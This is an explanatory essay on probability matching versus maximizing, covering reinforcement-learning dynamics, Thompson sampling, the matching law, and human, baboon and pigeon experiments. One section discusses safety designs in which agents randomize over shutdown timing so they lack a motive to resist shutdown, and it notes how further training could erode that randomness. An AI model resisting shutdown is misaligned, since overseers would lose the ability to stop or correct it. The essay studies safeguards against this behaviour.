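# Probability matching and maximizing in reward learning, and what they mean for AI safety

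## What do matching and maximizing mean?

Probability matching and maximizing are two ways of choosing repeatedly between options whose payoffs are uncertain. A maximizing agent always takes the option with the highest expected payoff. A matching agent chooses each option in proportion to how often it is correct, so an option that is right 70% of the time gets 70% of the choices. Psychologists have studied the contrast since the 1950s, mainly in people and animals guessing random events. It now also matters for artificial agents, because many of them learn from reward and some proposals for keeping them safe depend on the agents continuing to choose at random.

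### The light task

Suppose a light comes on in each trial, on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3. The trials are independent, so the sequence has no pattern to discover. The agent guesses a side before the light comes on and earns one point if correct.

An agent that always guesses left is correct in 70% of trials. A probability matcher guesses left in 70% of trials and right in the other 30%, with no way of telling which trials call for which guess. Its success rate is

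0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

Matching therefore earns about 12 fewer points than maximizing in every hundred trials. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues, 2017) gives the general formula. If the more frequent side comes up with probability p, maximizing earns p per trial on average and matching earns p² + (1 − p)², which is smaller whenever p is strictly between one half and one.

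An agent that guesses left with probability q earns an average of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q points per trial. This average increases linearly with q, including past the matching rate of 70%, and is highest at q = 1. Guessing left 85% of the time earns 0.64 points per trial, which is more than matching but less than always guessing left. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) calls this in-between behavior over-matching.

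"Probability matching" describes an agent's average choices, but not how the agent makes them. Feher da Silva and colleagues point out that an agent that repeats its guess after a success and switches after a failure will match exactly, because it guesses whichever side lit up last. It can do this without estimating the 70% or trying to reproduce it. Researchers still disagree about why people so often come close to matching in experiments of this kind.

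### Policies, and how reward changes them

Reward is the number an agent receives after acting, which in this task is one or zero. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, as the maximizer does. A mixture is a policy that gives two or more actions substantial probability in the same situation. An agent that guesses left after a high tone and right after a low tone uses both actions, but its policy is deterministic because it always makes the same guess after the same tone.

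Policy-gradient methods train a system by shifting its action probabilities in the direction estimated to raise reward. The simplest, REINFORCE, keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. *Small steps no more* (2025), a mathematical analysis of REINFORCE, gives the update rule. When an action earns a reward, its score rises by the product of the learning rate, the reward, and one minus the action's current probability. Every other action's score falls by the product of the learning rate, the same reward, and that action's own current probability. With two actions, the difference between the scores equals the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

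Suppose an agent already matches, with a 70% chance of guessing left, and takes one learning step at a learning rate of 0.1. If it correctly guesses left, the score for left rises by 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.03 and the score for right falls by 0.03, so the log-odds of left rise by 0.06. If it correctly guesses right, the score for right rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.07 and the score for left falls by 0.07, so the log-odds of left fall by 0.14. A wrong guess gets no reward, so the scores stay the same.

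| Event | How often | Change in log-odds of left | New probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses left, correct | 49% | +0.06 | 71.2% |
| Guesses right, correct | 9% | −0.14 | 67.0% |
| Guesses wrong | 42% | 0 | 70.0% |

A success on the right moves the policy more than twice as far, but it happens less than a fifth as often. The average change is 0.49 × 0.06 − 0.09 × 0.14, or about +0.017, toward left. More generally, if the agent guesses left with probability q, the average change in log-odds is 0.08 × q(1 − q), which is positive as long as the agent still makes both guesses. *Small steps no more* proves that with two actions of unequal average reward, the probability of the better one goes to 1, almost surely and for any constant learning rate. The theorem applies to a single choice repeated under fixed payoffs, as in the light task.

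Many implementations subtract a baseline, such as the recent average reward, from each reward, so that only better-than-usual outcomes strengthen an action. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives the update in that form. With a baseline of 0.5, wrong guesses weaken the action that produced them and right guesses count half as much as before, but the average change is still +0.017.

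### Four things called matching

The word "matching" has at least four technical meanings, and results about one do not apply to the others. Psychologists use "probability matching" to mean the behavior of the 58% agent above.

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed the matching law, which says that animals divide their choices in proportion to the reward they have obtained from each option. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* (Sakai and Fukai, 2008) restates the law as equal average reward per choice from every option the agent keeps using. The paper also warns against confusing the law with probability matching, and the light task shows the difference. Over a hundred trials, a maximizer makes all its guesses on the left and earns all its points there, so it satisfies the matching law without probability matching. A probability matcher makes 70 guesses on the left,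 worth 49 points, and 30 on the right, worth 9. It breaks the law because it makes 70% of its guesses on the left but gets 84% of its points there. Every other mixture of left and right also breaks the law, since a guess yields an average of 0.7 points on the left and 0.3 on the right.

An agent that guesses "right" on every trial also satisfies the matching law, though it earns 30 points per hundred trials. The law requires equal reward per choice among the options the agent uses and doesn't apply to options it has abandoned, so an agent can satisfy the law and still perform poorly. The law is more informative when an option's reward depends on how often the agent has been choosing it, as in many of the animal experiments for which the law is known, because a mixture of choices can then equalize the reward per choice.

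Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given what the agent has seen. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for allocating patients in clinical trials, and it is now a common method for learning which of several options gives the most reward. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) notes that some people call it probability matching, because the probability of choosing each action matches the probability that the action is optimal. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) points out that this name overlaps awkwardly with the psychologists' term.

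Thompson sampling draws a value for each unknown payoff at random from the agent's current beliefs, then takes the action that would be best if those values were true. In the light task, suppose the agent starts out treating every possible frequency of left as equally likely, then sees ten trials, seven of them on the left. The probability that left is the more frequent side is now about 89%, so Thompson sampling guesses left with probability of about 0.89. After a hundred trials with seventy on the left, that probability is above 99.9%. The guesses are random only because the agent is uncertain which side is more frequent, so they become less random as that uncertainty shrinks.

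Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe a common misconception that the algorithm draws a plausible outcome of the next trial. An agent that did so would be a probability matcher. It would guess left with probability 0.67 after the same ten trials, and would settle permanently near 0.7. The tutorial also gives an example that shows why Thompson sampling randomizes. After a thousand trials each, one action pays about 0.6 and a second about 0.4, while a third has an expected payoff of 0.4 after only a handful of trials. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It chooses the third more often than the second, even though they look equally good on average, because only the third might still turn out to be the best.

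In machine learning, matching a distribution means training a model until its outputs occur with specified frequencies. Those frequencies may come from a set of examples or from the rewards. Generative flow networks, for instance, learn to produce each result with probability proportional to its reward, so three answers with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 would appear 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. *FlowRL* (2025) and *GFlowRL* (2026) apply this idea to language models to try to keep several good lines of reasoning in use. A more familiar method is the KL penalty, which penalizes a policy during training for moving away from a reference policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that reward training with this penalty approximates a target distribution, which is the original model's output distribution reweighted by the reward.

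In the light task, a target proportional to reward is 70/30, the same as probability matching, but only because a correct guess pays the same on either side. If a correct guess on the right paid two points instead of one, the expected payoffs would be 0.7 for left and 0.6 for right, and a reward-proportional agent would guess left about 54% of the time. A probability matcher, which goes by how often each side is correct, would still guess left 70% of the time, and a maximizer would still guess left every time.

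### Stable mixtures and undisturbed ones

An agent loses nothing in the light task when it stops mixing its choices, but some safety designs need the mixture. The most developed of them trains agents to choose at random between being shut down earlier and later, on the reasoning that an agent with no preference about the timing has no motive to resist shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, report early tests of this design. They use a special reward because, they note, an ordinary one gives the agent no incentive to randomize. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that technical solutions of this kind reduce performance too much. Even if the lost performance were acceptable, the design would fail if later training removed the randomness or biased it toward one option. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes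 Jack a Dull Boy*, give reason to take this risk seriously. They argue that common methods for training language models to reason push each problem's solutions toward a single strategy, so far that accuracy collapses. Strategies for solving a math problem are less clearly defined than a choice between two actions, but this is the same kind of pressure that pushes an agent toward always choosing left in the light task.

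When an agent still randomizes at the end of training, we need to know what further training would do to its mixture of actions. The mixture is stable if further learning would return the agent to it after a small disturbance. But a mixture can also persist only because nothing has moved it yet.

Changing the lights to 50/50 is an example of the weaker kind. Every policy now has the same expected reward, and the average policy-gradient push is zero at every mixture. Suppose the agent starts at an even split and its first left guess happens to be correct. At a learning rate of 0.1, its probability of guessing left rises to about 52.5%. Because the average push is zero there too, learning has no tendency to undo the step, and an unlucky run of such steps can move the policy far from an even split. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement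 Learning*, go further and claim that training for expected reward makes a policy collapse onto few outcomes even when rewards are equal. Their own equation does not quite support that. In it, the gap between two equally good outcomes widens when some third outcome is worse, but the push is zero when every outcome has the same reward. They are right on the more important point, that ordinary expected reward has no mechanism for restoring a lost balance.

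Their proposed remedy gives an example of a stable mixture. It divides each reward by the agent's current probability of producing that outcome, so a rarely chosen action gets more credit when it is rewarded. In the original 70/30 task, with expected rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, their equation gives a push of 1.4 − 2q on the log-odds of left, where q is again the probability of guessing left. The push is zero at q = 0.7, −0.2 at q = 0.8 and +0.2 at q = 0.6, so an agent that moves away from 0.7 in either direction is pushed back towards it.

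An agent may split its guesses evenly between two options because learning keeps the split even, or because training never affected it. We can't distinguish these cases from a record of the agent's choices, since both policies have one bit of entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a policy is. We can distinguish them by shifting the policy to 60/40, resuming training, and seeing whether it returns to an even split.

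## Do people and animals match when they predict random outcomes?

People often come close to probability matching when they predict random events, but a group's average can match the odds even when few of its members do. Many people also move toward maximizing when they get practice, feedback or pay.

### Early experiments and the question of pay

Guessing tasks like the light task began as a way to study conditioning in people. In an experiment on "verbal expectation" published in 1939, L. G. Humphreys used a person's prediction in place of a conditioned response. In 1951 Grant, Hake and Hornseth varied how often the predicted event occurred and were the first to report matching. Estes and Straughan analyzed the task in 1954 with a linear learning model that predicts matching in the long run. Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, describe matching as the typical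 result of those years.

It matters whether a correct guess was worth anything to these people. In the 70/30 light task, guessing the right light instead of the left lowers the chance of being correct from 0.7 to 0.3. If correct guesses earn nothing, someone bored with guessing the left light might reasonably accept the lower chance for variety. If correct guesses earn money, switching to the right light for variety lowers the person's expected earnings.

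Siegel's *Theoretical Models of Choice and Strategy Behavior* (1959) proposed a theory of the task drawing on utility theory and statistical learning theory. Siegel and Goldstein published an experiment on two-choice decisions the same year. According to Vecon Lab's *Probability Matching Experiment*, a program for running the task with real or hypothetical pay, some economists and psychologists have found that matching is rare when correct guesses earn money. Vulkan's *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching* (2000) described continuing disagreement about what the term meant and whether the data were valid.

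### Pay, feedback and long practice

Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, tested whether people would still match under conditions that favor maximizing. They offered large payments and ran one experiment for 1,800 trials. After every 50 trials, they told people what proportion of their guesses had been correct and what proportion an optimal strategy would have gotten right.

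Koehler and James report that 6 of 16 people became strict maximizers in a 300-trial experiment, and 8 of 12 did in the 1,800-trial experiment. Strict maximizing meant choosing the more frequent outcome at least 50 times in a row. Someone who is matching in a 70/30 task has about one chance in 56 million of doing that in any given 50 trials, so these people had clearly stopped matching.

The difference between the two experiments is weaker evidence that practice helps, because a longer experiment gives more opportunities for a lucky run. Someone who chooses the better option 90% of the time throughout has about a 13% chance of making 50 such choices in a row within 300 trials, and about a 60% chance within 1,800. The groups were also small, at 16 and 12, and a gap this large would turn up about one time in four if practice made no difference. Koehler and James draw attention to the people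 who didn't maximize, despite hundreds of trials and repeated hints that a better strategy existed.

In *Introducing a Method for Calculating the Allocation of Attention* (2016), people divided their attention between two stimuli that differed in how well they predicted the correct response. Seventeen people received pay and feedback, and fifteen received neither. When one stimulus was three times as predictive as the other, the group with pay and feedback ended up between matching and maximizing, while the group without them ended up between matching and an even split. This comparison can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback.

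Newell and Rakow (2007), whose experiment Koehler and James review, tested feedback more directly. They told everyone the odds at the start, so later outcomes gave no new information about the odds. People who got feedback on their guesses still moved further toward maximizing than people who did not. Koehler and James suggest that this is simple reinforcement. Guesses of the more frequent outcome succeed more often, so people become more likely to repeat them, just as REINFORCE drifts toward left in the light task. In support, they note that feedback improves performance only when people make a prediction first, not when they just watch the outcomes.

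Money seems to matter less in some versions of the task. In one version run by Saldana and colleagues, people who guessed wrong could then select the correct answer and still collect the reward. Every strategy therefore earned the same amount, and a mistake added only a short delay and an extra key press. People maximized about as often as they did when mistakes cost them money. The sums may have been too small to make a difference, but people evidently don't need a financial penalty for mistakes to move toward maximizing.

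### The individuals behind the average

A group can choose the better option 70% of the time even if none of its members match. For example, if four people always choose it and six choose at random, the group averages 70%.

Saldana and colleagues therefore classified each person separately. Their participants chose between shapes on a screen and earned money for each correct choice. The best shape was correct in 70% of trials. With two shapes, the other was correct in 30%, and with three shapes, the other two were each correct in 15%. The table gives the strategies people used in their last 60 trials.

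| Options | Total trials | People | Maximizing | Over-matching | Matching or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 240 | 20 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Two | 480 | 39 | 13 | 8 | 18 |
| Three | 240 | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Three | 480 | 39 | 26 | 6 | 7 |

The last column overstates the number of matchers. In the longer two-option experiment, it includes eleven matchers, six people choosing at random and one who could have been either. Sixty choices also give only a rough estimate of someone's underlying rate, so the classification counted anyone between about 57% and 81% as a matcher, and some of those people may have been mildly over-matching. At most 12 of the 39 people were therefore matching, even though this is the kind of task best known for producing it.

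People also differ when they make only a few guesses and learn nothing between them. Rubinstein (2002) asked students to imagine a deck of 100 cards in four colors, 36 of them green. Five cards were drawn at random and put in separate envelopes, and the students guessed the color of each for imaginary prizes. Green is the best guess for every envelope. In two classes, of 50 and 74 students, 42% and 38% chose green all five times. About 30% of the students chose two greens and one of each other color, which is as close to the deck's proportions as five guesses allow.

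### Animals and children

Saldana and colleagues also gave the shapes task to Guinea baboons, using touch screens and pellets of dry wheat. Each baboon completed 2,400 trials in each condition. The baboons seemed to match at first, but they switched to maximizing by the second block of 240 trials. Halfway through the experiment they were choosing the best shape more than 95% of the time, whether there were two shapes or three. By the last block all of them were maximizing.

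Most baboons stopped maximizing in another experiment, where a baboon that chose the wrong shape could touch the correct one next and still get its pellet. Only 2 of 13 were maximizing at the end. Most of the others had settled on touching the same part of the screen every time, whatever shape was there. An observer who recorded only the shapes would think these baboons were choosing randomly, even though their choice of screen position was close to deterministic.

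Older experiments that Saldana and colleagues cite suggest that monkeys and rats tend to maximize, while fish, pigeons and cockroaches match. Young children appear to match less than adults do. These differences do not follow any obvious order of intelligence, since human adults behave more like fish, pigeons and cockroaches than like monkeys.

The methods differ too much to rank species with confidence. Animals usually get real rewards and long training, while human adults often get short experiments in which being right is the only reward. Some animal experiments let the subject correct its mistakes, which makes maximizing less common. A difference between fish and rats could therefore come from the procedure. The pigeon results also shouldn't be confused with those from the better-known experiments in which a pigeon's past choices affect its later rewards. The baboon study is better evidence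 about species differences because people and baboons did nearly the same task.

### Searching for patterns

One explanation is that people don't believe the sequence is random. Someone who thinks the lights follow a hidden rule will guess according to that rule, and any rule that fits the results so far has left coming up about 70% of the time. Their guesses will then match the odds, even though they are trying to be right every time.

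Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) found support for this idea. They used people's choices in the first half of an experiment, when the sequence was random, to identify matchers and maximizers. In the second half they introduced a real pattern, and the matchers were more likely to find and use it. An experiment by Wolford and colleagues (2004) also supports the idea. They made the outcomes alternate more often, which makes a sequence look more random to most people, and participants maximized more.

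The results with three shapes fit this explanation too. More options make patterns harder to look for, and Saldana and colleagues argue that people then give up the search and maximize. *Learning predictive statistics from temporal sequences* (2017) reports a similar shift with sequences of four symbols. People were closer to matching on the simplest sequences and moved toward maximizing on the more complex ones. However, the complex sequences had real structure, and maximizing meant choosing the most likely symbol in each context, so giving up the search for patterns can't explain this shift.

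*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (Koehler and James, 2009) tested the explanation by removing the sequence for some participants. Participants learned the results of 40 draws from a bag of 30 green and 10 red marbles. Some saw the marbles one at a time, while others learned only the totals. They then predicted 20 more draws, earning 50 cents for each correct guess. Some predicted each draw in turn, and others stated only how many times they would guess each color. People who had no sequence to study, or no way to put their guesses in order, matched as much as the rest. Rubinstein's students had no sequence to study either.

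The explanation also has a logical gap. A person's guess doesn't affect where the light comes on, so someone could guess left every time and still watch for patterns. Koehler and James (2014) suggest that matching may instead cause the search for patterns, because people who have already decided to guess the right-hand side 30% of the time need to work out when to do so.

Ellerby and Tunney (2018), in *The effects of heuristics and apophenia on probabilistic choice*, studied apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in noise. People who reported more apophenia seemed to match more in the standard task, but this reflected a link between apophenia and what people believed the odds were. Pattern search probably contributes to matching in long sequences, but it can't fully explain matching, because people also match without a sequence.

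### A quick answer to a different question

Koehler and James favor an explanation they call expectation matching. When told that a die has seven green faces and three red ones, most people quickly expect seven greens and three reds in ten rolls. This is a good estimate of the totals, but Koehler and James propose that people also use it to decide how to guess each roll, and so guess green seven times and red three times.

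One experiment used ten pairs of upside-down cups, each with a green cup and a red one. The experimenters had hidden a dollar coin under one cup in each pair, rolling a die that gave green a 70% chance. Players made all ten guesses before learning any results, knowing they would keep the coins they found. Before the cups were turned over, they compared two strategies, guessing green ten times (maximizing) and guessing green seven times (matching). More than 40% of those who had matched now picked ten greens as the strategy that would earn more. In a second experiment, people who made this comparison before playing were more likely to maximize. Many matchers seem simply not to have thought of maximizing.

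James and Koehler (2011), in *Banking on a Bad Bet*, made the total less prominent. One group made ten bets on a single game, such as rolling a die. Another group bet once on each of ten different games, including a bingo cage and a wheel of fortune. Every bet had the same 70/30 odds. In the single-game group, 38% of people strictly matched and 44% strictly maximized, compared with 3% and 70% in the ten-game group. This is strong evidence for expectation matching, because the best guess was equally obvious in both groups and only the ease of thinking about a total differed.

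If matching is a quick first answer, people who think more carefully should do it less. In the cups game, people who scored higher on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers chose the likelier color more often (correlation 0.40). Kogler and Kühberger (2007) got a larger effect by changing the instructions for Rubinstein's card task. They told one group that it was a test of statistical competence and asked them to reconsider their answers. In that group 43% maximized and 37% matched, compared with 15% and 61% in a group told that the task was like a lottery.

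Distraction has not had the effect this explanation predicts, which is that people with less attention to spare rely more on their first answer and match more. Wolford and colleagues found that a distracting second task reduced matching, while Otto and colleagues (2011) found no effect. Koehler and James reply that matching may be easy to think of but laborious to carry out, because people have to keep track of their past guesses. They acknowledge that no experiment had tested this directly.

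The evidence for expectation matching comes mostly from short games with known odds and no feedback. Expectation matching is a better explanation of why people match at first than of why some still match after hundreds of rewarded trials. The baboons' results suggest that an animal can learn to maximize through reward, without deliberating about strategy.

### Unfinished learning and short memory

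Some people who appear to match may still be learning. In Saldana and colleagues' 240-trial experiment, people chose the best shape about 70% of the time in the first 60 trials and more often after that. A researcher who stopped after 60 trials would have reported matching.

But most people still were not maximizing by the end of the longer version. With two shapes, 33% were maximizing after 480 trials, compared with 25% after 240 in the original experiment. The researchers found no statistically significant further increase over the second half of the longer version, but the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.063), so slow improvement may have continued.

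Feher da Silva and colleagues identify exploration and recency as the main immediate causes of matching. Exploration means trying an option that currently looks worse in case it turns out to be better. This doesn't help in the light task, because the light shows which guess was correct either way, but people may explore out of habit. Recency means giving too much weight to the latest outcomes. In a 70/30 task, someone who always guesses whichever side came up more often in the last three trials will guess left about 78% of the time. With a memory of five trials the figure is 84%, and with eleven it is 92%.

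This person's memory stays the same length however much they practice, so they would appear to over-match indefinitely. If they remembered only one trial, they would be following the win-stay, lose-shift strategy, which matches exactly. Ellerby and Tunney found no reliable relationship between win-stay, lose-shift behavior and the strategies people used, so this extreme form of recency doesn't seem to explain who matches.

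### Competition for the same reward

Matching can be a good strategy when several individuals compete for the same reward. Suppose ten animals forage at two sites. Each day a single unit of food appears, at the left site with probability 0.7 and at the right site with probability 0.3, and the animals at that site share it equally. If seven animals go left and three go right, each gets 0.1 units a day on average. An animal that switches from right to left would share with seven others and average only 0.0875, while one that switches from left to right would share with three others and average 0.075. No animal gains by switching, and the group as a whole matches the probabilities. Individual animals don't have to divide their own visits between the sites, though, because the same seven could go left every day.

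In *Of matchers and maximizers* (Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell, 2015), people made competitive choices in which either matching or maximizing earned more reward, and they learned to use whichever strategy was better. Learning models in which people avoid their competitors best explained their choices. The study shows that people can learn to match when matching earns more, but not that they match in the light task because they are used to competition. Baboons also forage in groups, yet they maximized when they had the screen to themselves.

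Brennan and Lo proposed a related evolutionary explanation, which Saldana and colleagues discuss. Suppose that in each generation the same choice is correct for everyone, left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and that those who choose wrongly leave no offspring. A population that always goes left dies out the first time right is correct. If a fraction q goes left, the population's long-run growth depends on 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7. Matching is then the best policy for the population, even though each individual has a better chance of reproducing by going left. But in the light task, a person who guesses wrong loses only one point and continues to the next trial. Saldana and colleagues also point out that this explanation does not explain why children and other primates maximize more than human adults do.

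### When matching appears and when it fades

Matching is most common when people choose between two options and think about a series of guesses as a whole. Many people match in a single round of five or ten guesses with known odds, so matching doesn't require a long sequence or any learning. Expectation matching best explains those cases. In longer experiments, pattern search and short memory probably keep some people from maximizing even after they have learned which option is better.

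People match less often when researchers describe the better strategy to them, present each bet as a separate game, or add a third option. The evidence is clearest for these three changes. Feedback on people's own guesses also helps, and pay often does, although some studies varied pay and feedback together. Long practice moves many people toward maximizing, but a substantial minority still don't maximize.

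When people change their choices under feedback, they mostly move toward maximizing. If 70/30 were a stable mixture for them, learning would bring them back toward it. The evidence is less clear for people who keep matching, because none of these experiments pushed a settled matcher to, say, 85% and then tested whether that person returned to 70%. We therefore can't tell whether something in their learning holds them at 70% or nothing has yet moved them away from it.

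## How do animals divide their choices when rewards depend on past choices?

In the light task, a left guess has the same chance of being right no matter how often the agent has guessed left before. In many animal experiments, by contrast, an option gives more reward after the animal has left it alone for a while. The animals usually keep using both options and tend to settle on a split where each gives about the same reward per choice. This split often earns close to the most reward available, but in some experiments it left the animals with about a third less food than they could have earned.

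### Ratio and interval schedules

On a variable-ratio schedule, every response has the same chance of being rewarded, as on a slot machine. If the chance is 1 in 30, a pigeon that pecks twice as fast gets twice as much food. On a variable-interval schedule, a reward becomes available after a random time and stays available until the animal next responds. If the average interval is three minutes, only about 20 rewards an hour become available, so pecking faster brings little extra food.

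Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, gives an example with two options. Option A is a ratio schedule that rewards 3% of choices of A. Option B is an interval schedule. On every trial, whether or not the agent chooses B, a reward has a 2% chance of becoming available at B, and it stays available until the agent next chooses B.

If the agent chose B on the last trial, B now gives a reward with probability 0.02. The probability rises to 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04, if the agent skips B for one trial, and to about 0.23 if it skips B for twelve.

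An agent that always chooses A earns 3 rewards per hundred trials, and one that always chooses B earns 2. The best plan is to choose A twelve times, then B once, and repeat, which earns 4.55. This plan requires counting to twelve but no randomness. An agent that can't count can earn nearly as much, 4.4, by choosing B at random on about 10% of trials.

### Herrnstein's pigeons

*Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (Herrnstein, 1961) reported the experiment behind the matching law. Three hungry pigeons pecked at a red key and a white key for brief access to grain, with each key on its own interval schedule. The average intervals were 3 minutes on both keys, 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, or 1.8 and 9 minutes. In a fourth arrangement, one key had an average interval of 1.5 minutes and the other never gave grain. Every arrangement made about 40 rewards an hour available in total, so only their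 division between the keys changed. For 1.5 seconds after a pigeon switched keys, no peck could produce grain, a penalty known as a changeover delay.

The pigeons stayed on most pairs for 35 sessions or more, and Herrnstein used the last five. Each key's share of the pecks was close to its share of the rewards, with a largest discrepancy of about 8%. If B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards the pigeon got from them, the matching law is

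B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂).

For keys that the animal uses, the matching law is equivalent to R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂, where R is rewards and B is pecks, so every key gives the same reward per peck. With intervals of 1.8 and 9 minutes, the keys supply about 33.3 and 6.7 rewards an hour. A pigeon that makes 3,000 pecks an hour satisfies the law by making 2,500 on the first key and 500 on the second, so that each reward takes 75 pecks on either key.

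The pigeons' response to a change in schedules also gives some evidence that this mixture is stable. Two of them began with a 9-minute schedule on the red key and a 1.8-minute schedule on the other, so the red key gave rewards less often. For the next 37 sessions, only pecks on the red key were rewarded, and both pigeons moved nearly all their pecks there. When the earlier schedules returned, both went back to roughly their earlier division within 20 sessions.

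Matching was less accurate without the changeover delay. Two pigeons that got about 66% of their rewards from one key made only 50% and 56% of their pecks on it. This is undermatching, in which choices are closer to an even split than the law predicts. Herrnstein suggested that without the delay, the first peck after a switch sometimes produced food, which rewarded switching.

Undermatching is common enough that Baum's generalized matching law, from 1974, includes an exponent for it. The ratio of choices equals the ratio of rewards raised to that exponent, apart from any constant bias toward one option. The exponent is typically about 0.8, so an animal that gets four times as much reward from one option as from the other chooses it about three times as often. That is 75% of the time, instead of the 80% that exact matching would give.

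In *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, Trepka, Spitmaan and colleagues (2021) found undermatching in 16 mice and 4 monkeys whose better option changed without warning. Uncollected rewards stayed available for the mice but not for the monkeys. The monkeys would have earned the most by always choosing the better picture, which would also have satisfied the matching law, but they sometimes chose the other one. Undermatching therefore doesn't require uncollected rewards to stay available. The animals may fail to notice which option is better, credit rewards to the wrong choice, or choose too randomly.

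### Melioration

Melioration is a tendency to shift toward whichever option currently gives more reward per choice. In *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), Herrnstein argued that this process produces the matching law. The shifting stops when all the options still in use give equal reward per choice, or when only one is left.

In the light task, a meliorating agent would end up always guessing left, but Prelec's example has a different result. The table shows what happens when an agent chooses B at random on a given share of trials. Option A gives 3 rewards per hundred choices, whatever that share is.

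| Share of choices on B | Rewards per 100 choices of B | Total rewards per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 3.0 |
| 10% | 16.9 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 66% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An agent that starts by choosing B 10% of the time gets more than five times as much reward per choice from B as from A, so it chooses B more often. B's reward per choice then falls, but stays above A's until B makes up about 66% of choices. Beyond that point, B yields less per choice than A and the agent shifts back. The 66% mixture is therefore stable under melioration, although it yields only as much total reward as never choosing B.

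Melioration fails to maximize reward here because it compares average payoffs. To earn the most, an agent has to compare marginal payoffs, meaning the extra reward from one more choice of each option. When the agent chooses B 10% of the time, the average choice of B pays 0.169 rewards, but an additional choice adds only about 0.03, the same as a choice of A. The agent would have collected most of the reward from that additional choice on its next visit to B anyway.

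### Experiments that separate matching from maximizing

Herrnstein's original arrangement can't show whether pigeons match or maximize, because with two interval schedules both rules lead to nearly the same division of pecks. The division also has little effect on the reward rate. Prelec calculates this for a pigeon that makes 100 pecks a minute on a 3-minute and a 6-minute key. The best division yields 29.56 rewards an hour, and an even split yields 29.51. Even pecking twice as often at the poorer key yields 99.3% of the maximum. Chance alone moves the hourly total by about five rewards, so a pigeon would need hundreds of hours to learn the best division from its total rewards, yet many animals match within a session or two.

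Pairing a ratio schedule with an interval schedule separates matching from maximizing more clearly. An animal that maximizes would spend most of its time on the ratio key and occasionally visit the interval key to collect a waiting reward, while one that matches would choose the interval key much more often. Herrnstein and Heyman ran this experiment with four pigeons in 1979. According to Prelec, the birds gave up an average of 60 rewards an hour, or 30% of their total. They came close to matching, except that they pecked the ratio key 1.8 times as much as strict matching predicts. Maximizing would also favor the ratio key, but Prelec attributes this bias to faster pecking on ratio schedules.

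Prelec also used these data to check a strange consequence of matching, that raising the interval key's reward rate should not increase total reward. Matching requires the same average reward per choice on both keys, and the ratio key fixes that average, so total reward depends only on the number of choices. The interval key's scheduled rate rose from 90 to 120 to 240 rewards an hour across three conditions, while the ratio key stayed the same. Two of the birds used the ratio key substantially, and their average totals were 269, 249 and 271. The other two rarely used the ratio key, and their totals rose. Two birds are a small sample, but a maximizer would have collected many of the extra 150 rewards an hour by continuing as before.

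In Heyman and Herrnstein's 1986 follow-up, pigeons moved away from a good policy. The timer for one option ran continuously, while the timer for the other ran only when the pigeon was choosing that option, so the second option behaved like a ratio schedule. Herrnstein describes two pigeons that began a new condition by spending a quarter or less of their time on the continuous option, which happened to get them nearly the maximum amount of food. Over several weeks they shifted toward the continuous option until they matched, and their food rate fell by more than a third. Across the whole experiment, the pigeons got less food than they would have by choosing at random. Herrnstein also cites field observations of pied wagtails, small birds that seem to make the same mistake by spending too much time at a food source they should visit only occasionally.

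Mazur's 1981 experiment used another two-key arrangement and also found that pigeons matched even though doing so earned them less food. *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization* (Vaughan, 1981) tested melioration directly. The way a pigeon divided its choices in one period set the reward rate on each key in the next. Vaughan could give one key the higher current rate even though moving toward it would lower the pigeon's overall rate. A maximizing pigeon would stay where the overall rate was high, while a meliorating pigeon would move toward the key with the higher current rate. The pigeons moved and ended up with less food. *Melioration revisited* (Bland, Cowie and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment, and most of the pigeons again followed the current rates.

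People can make the same mistake. Herrnstein reports an experiment with Vaughan and Prelec in which 17 people had ten minutes to press either of two keys. Each press paid a few cents and started a delay, which was two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2. Both delays grew with the share of key 1 presses in the last ten trials. Each press of key 1 saved two seconds at once but added 0.4 seconds to each of ten delays, for a net loss of two seconds. Always pressing key 2 would have kept the delay at four seconds. Sixteen of the 17 people mostly pressed key 1, and a few pressed it nearly every time and waited about six seconds between presses.

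### The maximizers' replies

Defenders of maximizing argued that the pigeons valued leisure as well as food. A ratio schedule gives food only for work, while an interval schedule's timer keeps running when the animal rests. A pigeon that prefers the interval key may be giving up food for leisure to maximize their combined value.

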